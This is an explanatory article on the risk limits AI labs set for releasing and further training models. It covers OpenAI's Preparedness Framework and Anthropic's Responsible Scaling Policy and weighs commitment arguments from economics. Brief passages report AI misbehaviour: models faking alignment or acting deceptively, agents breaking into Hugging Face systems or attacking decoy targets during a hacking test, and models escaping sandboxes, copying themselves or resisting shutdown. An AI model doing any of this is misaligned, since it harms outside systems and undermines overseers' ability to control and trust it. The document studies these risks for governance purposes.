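# Limits set in advance on deploying and developing AI models, and the hard cases that test them

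## What are deployment and development limits?

Deployment and development limits are levels of risk that an AI company sets in advance for its own models. The deployment limit is the highest level of risk at which the company says it will make a model available to people outside the company. The development limit is higher, and is the highest level at which the company says it will keep making the model more capable. If a model's risk falls between the two, the company may keep training it but may not release it.

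The companies concerned are the frontier labs, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A lab that sets limits usually publishes them in a safety framework, a policy on severe risks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the same report. This practice is still mostly voluntary, and labs revise their frameworks often, so a claim about "OpenAI's limit" needs a date to be clear.

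### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. The lab then trains it further, with feedback and on narrower tasks, to make it more useful and shape its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power when the model runs. A model can therefore become much more capable after its first large training run. All of this work counts as development, whether or not the lab releases the result.

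Labs test a model during and after training, and their own staff often use it before anyone else does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An example is a coding agent that works on the lab's private code. Internal versions often have fewer restrictions than public ones. Labs use "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs.

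On its own, "deployment" usually means release outside the lab, either to everyone through a chatbot or to a few chosen customers. But when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how legal texts use the word for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

A decision to stop can fall at any of these stages, and OpenAI supplied an example of each in 2026:

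- During internal use: it paused access to a model built for long tasks, because limited use by staff had turned up failures that its tests had missed, as it reported in July in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- During training: it halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August.
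- Before release: it delayed a model called Astra while it strengthened the protections around it, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from September.

Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a regular decision point during development.

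### OpenAI's two limits of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, was the first document to state the two limits clearly as a pair. OpenAI committed to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The commitment covered catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of many people being killed or severely harmed.

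A safeguard (OpenAI called it a "mitigation" at the time) is any measure that lowers risk. Some safeguards reduce the danger of merely possessing the model, such as keeping the weights on isolated machines and limiting access to a short list of staff. Others reduce the danger of people using it, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring what users do.

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research without human direction. Each category had four levels. In general terms, the cybersecurity levels were as follows.

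| Level | What the model can do | What the lab may do if this is the score after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help attackers only with side work, such as translation or data analysis | Deploy it and develop it further |
| Medium | Make skilled attackers much more productive, for example by a better than twofold saving of time on key tasks | Deploy it and develop it further |
| High | Find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems unaided, or carry out such an operation from a detailed plan | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
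| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity, across all software, unaided, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a bare statement of the goal | Neither, except for work that makes it safer |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists when the attack comes. OpenAI based its levels on the idea that few people are skilled at attacking computers. At Medium, the model speeds up people who already have the skill. At High, people without it can get the same results, though they may still have to supply a plan. At Critical, the model can supply the plan too, and OpenAI thought a single actor could then cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. OpenAI called its placement of the levels "speculative" and expected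 to revise it.

Each rung is a capability threshold, meaning that the lab takes on certain duties once a model has the ability described. A risk threshold is a level of harm above which the risk counts as unacceptable, such as this invented example: "no more than one chance in a million per year of an attack that kills a thousand people". OpenAI's 2023 text somewhat blurred the two by defining risk levels by what the model could do. The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped Low and Medium and explicitly used the term capability thresholds, with High requiring safeguards before deployment and Critical requiring them during development as well. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

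The 2023 ladder for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also relied on the idea of uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. A model was Low if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. It was High if, among other things, its help enabled someone with an introductory university course in biology to create such a weapon. Using textbooks as the baseline is a way to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The baseline can change, since a model may add less risk if a rival has already released one with the same ability. Biology is also the standard example of a dual-use field, where the same ability serves good and harmful ends. For example, help with laboratory work can be used to develop a vaccine or make a weapon.

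### Two scores, and the highest category

OpenAI gave each category two scores. For pre-mitigation risk, its staff tested the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst case they knew how to produce. For post-mitigation risk, they ran the same tests with safeguards in place. The lab used the first score to guide how heavily it guarded the weights against theft, and the second to determine whether it could deploy the model or develop it further.

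For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for a model released in 2024, describes a biology test. Testers randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions relevant to creating a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to refuse such questions. Comparing the groups measures uplift, and the research-only version shows what the model could contribute without refusals.

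A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, so low scores elsewhere could not offset a high one. GPT-4o scored Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and Medium for persuasion, so its overall score was Medium. Articles and chatbots produced with the model were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which OpenAI judged just enough for a Medium score. These scores were for the model before safeguards, so GPT-4o met the deployment limit without them.

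### An invented model under the two rules

Suppose a lab working under the December 2023 rules trains a model called Heron. Before safeguards, Heron scores Low for weapons, Medium for persuasion and autonomy, and High for cybersecurity because, given a detailed plan, it can carry out an attack on a well-defended network without human guidance. Its overall score is High, so the lab may not release it in this state. The lab must also strengthen its security so that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without its protections.

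The lab now trains Heron to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, adds monitoring, and limits its strongest cyber functions to vetted security firms. It retests the protected version, still trying to elicit the most dangerous behavior it can, and the cybersecurity score falls to Medium. Because no category is now above Medium, the lab may release Heron and continue training it. If the score had stayed at High, the lab could have kept training Heron but would have had to delay its release.

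Trusted access means giving a risky capability only to vetted users. OpenAI chose this for Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, and planned to give a small group of testers the advanced cyber functions first. The 2023 framework already mentioned release to trusted parties as a potentially effective safeguard. But trusted access is hard to fit into the scoring, because vetting users doesn't change how well the model performs on a hacking test. Somebody has to judge how much the vetting helps.

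Some months later, the lab plans a larger training run and forecasts that the next Heron will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity before safeguards are applied. Under the development limit, enough safeguards must be in place by the time the model reaches that level, even if the lab doesn't plan to release it. Since the new Heron has no customers yet, the most important safeguards are isolated machines, a short list of people with access, and strict controls on copying the weights. OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that a model at this level would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

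If the new Heron scores High with all this in place, the lab can continue to train it but cannot release it. To release it, the lab would need further safeguards strong enough to bring the score down another level to Medium. If the score stays at Critical, the lab must stop work that makes Heron more capable, though it can continue work that makes it safer.

Under the 2023 wording, both limits applied to the score after safeguards, so a model with Critical abilities could in principle still be released if sufficiently strong safeguards brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI also defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the lab's own staff could use the new Heron, which was at High after safeguards, subject to the security rules. This seems a considerable gap, given the looser restrictions and wider permissions that Kwon and Casper describe for internal systems.

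### Usage rules and refusals

Deployment and development limits are rules for the lab, and they apply before a model has any customers. Usage policies instead restrict what customers may do with the model. OpenAI's policies at the time of GPT-4o, for instance, banned using the model to intentionally deceive others or to get around its safeguards, and the company monitored use and acted on violations.

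Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could not release a model that scored High for persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. It left the matter to its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must withhold a model, so OpenAI breaks no limit by releasing a model that a customer then uses to run an election campaign, even though the customer may be breaking OpenAI's rules.

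A refusal is smaller still, a single response in which the model declines a request. Many refusals have nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people from recordings of their voices, to protect their privacy. The released version correctly refused 98% of such requests, up from 83% in an early version. This improvement did not affect the model's Preparedness score.

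Refusals and usage rules count as safeguards when they address a severe risk. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, listed both among its deployment mitigations, alongside monitoring and enforcement. They can therefore help lower a model's risk score, but they don't block every harmful request. By OpenAI's figures, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab still has to decide whether the risk from the requests that get through, after adding monitoring and restricted access, is low enough for release. Refusals and usage rules do very little against theft of the model's weights, because a thief has agreed to no policy and can train the refusals away. For this reason, OpenAI's 2023 rules tied the protection of the weights to the score before safeguards.

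## Why set the limits before the model exists?

Supporters of advance limits argue that a lab's judgement gets worse as release approaches, that safeguards take a long time to build, that outsiders can only hold a lab to a rule they have seen, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a conditional promise. Deciding early needs a defence because waiting for better information is usually sensible. A lab that finished and tested each model before deciding whether to release it would know far more about the model than anyone knew a year earlier.

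### How the choice changes on release day

The economist Thomas Schelling studied decisions that people make one way in advance and another way when the moment comes. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he described a person who decides now to skip dessert tonight but knows he will want it when it arrives. Such a person has reason to take the later choice away from himself. Schelling wrote that he would even pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected. Cases like these are exceptions to the usual assumption that more options are better. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Ulysses Revisited*, named after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

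A lab that sets a limit early does so before it has a finished model to sell. Later, it may have a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, customers waiting for it, and a rival close behind. Its staff may then sincerely find the same test results less worrying than they would have a year earlier.

Schelling also gave a reason to be cautious about binding yourself in advance. He noticed that he wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so the self who preferred to stay in bed had no say. A lab that writes a strict rule when it is under little pressure is in a similar position, because the rule isn't yet delaying anything. Its early judgement is better than its later one only if the later pressures distort its view of the risk. Excitement about a launch probably does, but a rival's release might be a good reason to reconsider.

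Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that deciding late can go wrong even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain but would build levees to protect any that were there. People who know this build there, and the government then builds the levees. It does what is best in the circumstances at each step, but ends up with an outcome it could have avoided by banning the houses.

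Their general argument has two periods. In the first, the public acts partly on what it expects the government to do in the second. In the second, the government takes those actions as given and ignores how expectations of its choice helped to shape them. By the government's own measure, the result is worse than under the best rule, unless the expectations had no effect or their effect made no difference to the outcome. In their application of this argument to inflation, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. Policymakers who are free to choose each year are therefore tempted to raise inflation above what people expect. The public comes to expect the higher inflation, so the country gets more inflation without lower unemployment.

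Something similar could happen inside a lab. If managers expect the leadership to release the next model whether or not the safeguards are ready, they have little reason to spend a year's budget on safeguards. The leaders then have a finished model without safeguards, which is when a delay costs the most. If everyone had believed that the model would not be released without safeguards, the managers would have budgeted for them.

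It is hard to convince people that a lab will keep the limits it sets for itself. Schelling pointed out that a promise needs somebody to receive it. The law doesn't enforce a promise to oneself, which he called a vow, because the person who made it can always let himself off. A voluntary safety framework is closer to a vow than to a contract, because the lab that wrote it can usually rewrite it.

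Elster came to doubt how much self-binding there is in politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) recalled a criticism from his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that political actors never want to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. Seip's criticism fits safety frameworks fairly well. The staff who write one may want to bind their colleagues who work on products, and a lab may hope that its rule will become a law that binds its rivals.

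### A release worth 10

Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 units to a lab but has an expected harm of 30 units, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The lab would bear 5 units of this harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining 25. When the time comes to decide, the lab compares its gain of 10 with its own loss of 5 and releases the model. On average, the lab ends up 5 units better off, while everyone together, including the lab, ends up 20 units worse off.

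A penalty for breaking the rule changes the lab's choice only if it is greater than 5. The penalty could be a fine, resignations, lost contracts or a new law. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be greater than 10 to have the same effect.

A lab with these numbers could have two reasons to adopt the rule, even though keeping it means giving up a gain of 5. On Schelling's account, the people who write the rule care about the whole harm of 30, and fear that on release day they or their successors will care mainly about the lab's gain of 5. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning applies even to a lab that always counts only its own gains. Suppose a believable rule earns the lab trust from governments, customers and staff, and this trust is worth 8 to the lab. The lab then gains 8 by keeping the rule, compared with 5 by releasing the model with no rule. But once it has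 the trust, it could gain another 5 by breaking the rule. People who foresee this won't trust the lab unless breaking the rule carries a penalty of more than 5.

New information can make the rule the worse option. In the table, only the expected harm changes, while the value of release stays at 10 and the lab's share of the harm stays at one sixth.

| Expected harm | Lab's share | Lab's gain from release | Gain to everyone together | Would a penalty of 7 stop the lab? |
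|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 5 | −20 | Yes |
| 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 | No |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 | No |

If better tests bring the expected harm down from 30 to 6, a rule that still forbids release forgoes a net benefit of 4, or more if customers benefit too. With a penalty of 12, the lab would hold the model back even if it were harmless. With a penalty of 7, the lab would release the model when the harm is 6, as it should, but also when the harm is 15 and release does more harm than good overall. A penalty of about 8.3 would lead the lab to the right decision in every case in this example, but nobody could calculate such a figure for a real model. This is a reason to let a lab revise its limit when the evidence changes, rather than rely on the penalty alone.

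### Safeguards take time

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave a more practical reason for deciding early: many of the safeguards needed at High or Critical take time to put in place. In one of its invented scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, and new estimates suggest the next model will reach Critical for cybersecurity within six months, by the end of its training. After an urgent review, OpenAI stops training that model until it has enough safeguards. A lab that waited for the finished model before deciding what Critical required would have lost those six months of preparation time.

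Anthropic's experience gives some idea of the timescale. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and switched on the policy's "ASL-3" safeguards, which are mainly aimed at chemical and biological weapons, 20 months later, in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, the company reported that the requirement for these safeguards had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers (Anthropic, 2026).

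*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky from February 2026, explains why this took so much work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, believes the company would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) without something very much like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. This is probably the best evidence for early limits, but it comes from the company and from an employee who worked on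 the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one.

The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

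Setting limits early seems to have stopped working at the next level up. Most people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something about as drastic. The earlier urgency disappeared, and staff had to choose between long shots and gradual improvement. An early limit can speed up work on a safeguard that is within reach, but otherwise it amounts to a promise to stop, and a lab gets little from that if it doesn't intend to stop.

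### What outsiders can see

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". OpenAI's 2023 limits were simple in this way, at least on paper, because anyone could see that a model with a published score of High after safeguards should not be on sale. In the example above, making a breach easier to see strengthens the rule by making the penalty more likely. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, argue that Anthropic's earlier promise to pause worked this way, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They add that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

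But outsiders see the rule and the announced score, and rarely the work behind the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management standards. It showed that some companies had weakened their commitments without explanation, which nobody could have noticed if the frameworks had been secret, but it couldn't establish whether the companies followed their frameworks. Most of the companies had no documented risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit team with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

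This matters because a lab has a lot to lose from an honest High or Critical score. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argued that labs need internal auditors because the high cost of a pause tempts them to comply only superficially. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for independent outside audits of its scores, but let its own safety advisory group, leadership and board decide when they took place. A published limit therefore exposes a lab that openly ignores a High or Critical score, but is much less useful when a lab convinces itself that a risky model deserves a lower one.

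### Promises that cost nothing yet

An if-then commitment is a promise that takes effect only when a model gains a particular capability. Karnofsky described the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the lab must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them.

His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. If a model can do this, the lab may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain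 them. A lab that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

Karnofsky thought that people with opposite views of AI could accept if-then commitments without first agreeing on timing. Those who expect the dangerous ability within a year can look forward to strong safeguards soon, while those who expect it in several decades, or never, are agreeing to little more than some testing. Such commitments have spread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as a key part of the labs' safety frameworks.

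But the agreement between sceptics and worriers about what to do if a model becomes dangerous lasts only while they can tell whether one has. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, so the promise did affect its own conduct. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but this mostly didn't happen.

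*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post, suggests that people setting limits in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. This is a weak basis for accusing anyone of breaking promises, since nobody had made these promises and the post chose its conditions with hindsight. But people get used to each new ability as it arrives, and a dated text gives them something to compare their present reactions with.

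Karnofsky listed other limitations of the method in 2024. It suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and he did not expect voluntary promises alone to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### The case for deciding later

Karnofsky himself now criticizes rigid early limits. He led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause. In his 2026 essay, he calls any rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing if its drafters foresee the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they don't.

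Developers who set limits in advance may well not foresee what later models can do. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks unaided. Schelling worried more generally that people might make binding promises they come to regret, and he thought only experience could show whether the freedom to make such promises does more good than harm.

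A reasonable reply is to let a lab change its limits, but only slowly and by a procedure it has stated in advance. Kydland and Prescott suggested making economic rules hard to change except in an emergency, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. Schelling noted that the law often guards against rash acts by imposing a delay, during which the rash mood will probably pass. Two years is far too long for AI, but a lab could publish its reasons for raising a limit and then wait a few months, so that the change comes too late to apply to the model already waiting for release. In the numerical example, the lab should be able to revise its rule because the expected harm has fallen from 30 to 6, but not because the value of release to the lab has risen from 10 to 15.

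OpenAI's 2023 procedure put some checks on changes. Staff who wanted a change had to write up the evidence for and against it, the advisory group assessed the case, the leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. But there was no waiting period, and the leadership could decide without the advisory group.

Early limits can also lead staff to work on passing the test instead of reducing the danger. Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will try to meet its letter rather than its spirit. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found an example in a made-up scorecard that OpenAI used to illustrate its system. The imaginary model wrote political articles as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and safeguards brought its persuasiveness down to that of a low-quality article. Mowshowitz pointed out that if the safeguard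 was simply to refuse political requests, the model could still persuade people of many other things, so the score would have fallen much more than the danger.

A company may also be tempted not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed leaving a margin, so that the safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the ability is near, and having outside teams try to defeat them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months, and less depends on any one threshold. This probably makes candour easier, but it also means that a bad finding triggers less of a response. Judging case by case doesn't remove the temptation either, because a lab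 that wants to release a model has the same motive to find it safe, and outsiders have no earlier rule against which to check the finding.

The remaining objection is that a published limit can reassure people more than it should. A footnote in Anthropic's policy had long allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did not keep to similar ones. Many people missed this or gave it little weight. One reader commented on Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, had described the policy as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They conclude that it is better for a lab to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. This is a good argument for printing the exceptions next to the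 promise, but it counts against early limits only if an honest version would be too weak to be worth having.

### Practising under pressure

OpenAI's 2023 framework also included rehearsing for release day. The safety advisory group was to call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and test how the organisation would respond under the pressures of its own business and culture. OpenAI did not describe a specific exercise. A drill could give managers an invented Critical score two weeks before a launch, with customers already signed up, to see who calls a halt and whether anyone overrules them.

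The terms were fairly loose. The plan only recommended a yearly drill, and the leadership made the final decision on whether to hold one, although the board could overrule them. A drill would presumably test how those same leaders acted under pressure. Mowshowitz wrote that the drills, and the outside checks announced with them, work "if you mean it" and are "easy to ignore if you don't". The plan also didn't require OpenAI to tell the public when it had held a drill or what it had learned.

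## Why are there two limits, and where do labs put them?

Labs set a development limit as well as a deployment limit because a model can do severe harm before anyone outside the lab has permission to use it. If customers were the only source of danger, a deployment limit would be enough, since a lab could keep a risky model to itself and go on training it.

### Harm from an unreleased model

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the lab's protections. How well the lab must guard against theft depends on who would want the model. In 2023, OpenAI described a hypothetical model with a High score for persuasion and named foreign disinformation groups as likely thieves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help people with basic training to make known kinds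 of biological or chemical weapons. For models that could stand in for the few specialists able to design new kinds, it recommends much stronger security, probably around "SL4". The research organisation RAND uses this label for security that can stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

Employees already have access to the model, so they don't need to steal it. Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, a lab should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access would get no significant help from them in causing a catastrophe. Such an insider may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and may be able to modify the model. Anthropic therefore suggests a usage policy for the lab's own staff, with controls strong enough that nobody, including the chief executive, can get round it. These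 are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them if other labs don't.

A model can also cause harm by its own actions during training and testing, when it may be running code and using tools. In 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation of the test's hardest tasks, with decoy targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, the GPT-5.6 Sol model went after the decoys in 56% of runs instead of solving the task. The model had instructions to develop attacks, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, but labs must give such instructions to measure hacking ability.

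Some harm inside a lab would be much harder to notice. Anthropic worries about models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, because such a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. OpenAI's related worry about self-improvement is that AI could speed up AI research until the lab's oversight can't keep up. This risk has little to do with selling the model to the public, so in its April 2025 framework OpenAI requires strong protection against theft for a model at the High level for self-improvement, but lists no safeguards specific to release.

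### Why the development limit is higher

There are two limits mainly because far fewer people can reach an unreleased model. Suppose a lab will accept at most 10 units of expected harm a year from any model. Once released, even with safeguards, a certain model has a 5% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. Kept inside the lab, it has a 0.5% chance, through theft, an insider or its own actions. The lab could release the model only if the catastrophe would do at most 200 units of harm, since 5% of 200 is 10. It could develop the model if the catastrophe would do up to 2,000 units, ten times as much, because the chance of harm is ten times lower.

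The numbers are invented, but they show when the two limits should move closer together. If the lab gives thousands of staff an unrestricted version and runs many copies with internet access, the chance of harm inside the lab might rise to 2.5%, and the development limit would then fall from 2,000 to 400. If the main danger is that the model will act on its own, withholding it from customers may not lower the risk much. A wide gap between the limits makes most sense for dangers that require a malicious user.

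The other reason is that more work on a model can make it safer. Engineers can't train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or find out which tricks defeat the refusals, until they have the model. The gap between the limits gives them time to do this while the model is still private. If both limits were at the same level, the lab would have to stop work as soon as it found it needed better safeguards.

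Further development may also produce defences for other people. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them, and OpenAI expected in August 2026 that models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models. This is a reasonable argument for some gap between the two limits, but development still needs an upper limit. The next model can always be expected to bring better defences than the last, so the argument could otherwise justify any amount of further development.

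That limit can depend on a lab's safeguards as well as on the model's abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists as one common element a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready. Under this approach, a lab with good safeguards can develop more capable models than a lab with poor ones.

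### How OpenAI's wording changed

Both of OpenAI's 2023 limits depended on a model's score after safeguards. OpenAI dropped this score in April 2025. It had come to see rerunning the same capability tests on a model with safeguards in place as a "flawed approach", and it wanted to assess each safeguard separately. It also removed the Low and Medium levels, which had not affected its decisions in practice.

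Under the 2025 rules, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. To show that malicious users won't cause severe harm, they can argue that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. The third argument covers trusted access, which was hard to fit into the old scores.

The lab must then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage on the scale it had named in 2023, but did not say how low the probability of it must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, called the standard for High "super vague" and pointed out that sufficiently minimising the risk seems to be the right requirement at any level of danger. The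 criticism is fair, because although the 2023 levels were also open to dispute, an outsider could at least see that High was above Medium.

The new wording also changed how the two limits relate. The 2023 rules let a lab tolerate more remaining risk during development than at release. The 2025 rules use the same phrase for both stages, but the duty begins before deployment at High and during development at Critical. OpenAI can release a model at either level if its leadership accepts the safeguards. It released Astra with a Critical rating on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

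OpenAI's 2025 table of duties requires it to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any. OpenAI would have to meet the standard as well as specify it, because it also required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The halt instruction, read literally, requires only the specification. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, it was still describing the update as future work.

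OpenAI partly closed the gap that its 2023 rules had left around internal use. A model at the High level for cybersecurity now needs safeguards against misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explained that a model able to get past its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. However, OpenAI does not define "large-scale", and it has no matching rule for internal use of models at the High level for biology.

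The abilities that count as Critical changed as well.

| Category | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 | Effect on the development limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits of all severities across all software projects, or new attacks on well-defended targets from a bare goal | Zero-day exploits of all severities in many well-defended critical systems, or the same new attacks | Stricter |
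| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process with equipment | The same, without the part about helping anyone create a known threat | Looser |
| Autonomy and AI research | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, or escapes current security, or does AI research fully autonomously | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months | Looser for self-copying and escape |
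| Persuasion | Persuades almost anyone to act against their natural interest | None | Removed |

The 2025 cybersecurity test covers fewer systems, so a model can reach Critical more easily, which makes the rule stricter. Under the 2023 wording, a model would not have met that half of the test if even one program had no flaw it could exploit. Mowshowitz had asked OpenAI in 2023 to replace "all software projects" with a majority or a substantial percentage, and the change went in the direction he wanted. The practical effect may be small, because a model can reach Critical by meeting either half of the test, and the other half stayed the same.

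OpenAI's 2023 framework would have rated a model Critical if it let a complete beginner make a known biological weapon. Under the 2025 wording, the model would presumably be High, because High covers help for people with a basic technical background. OpenAI would have to protect the weights and put safeguards in place before release, but would not have to stop development. The 2023 framework also rated a model High if it helped an expert create a new but less dangerous threat, because this was an early sign of worse abilities. Under the 2025 wording, that ability alone no longer makes a model High.

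The change to autonomy seems more serious. A model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but sets no High or Critical level for. OpenAI thought the threat was not yet understood well enough for formal limits, and planned to add them later. Until then, a model autonomous enough to trigger the 2023 development limit would trigger the new one only if it also reached Critical for hacking or AI research.

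When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it gave up a development limit as well as a deployment limit. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning and quoted the old Critical level in response. His objection is strongest at that level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything would be dangerous to the lab's own staff.

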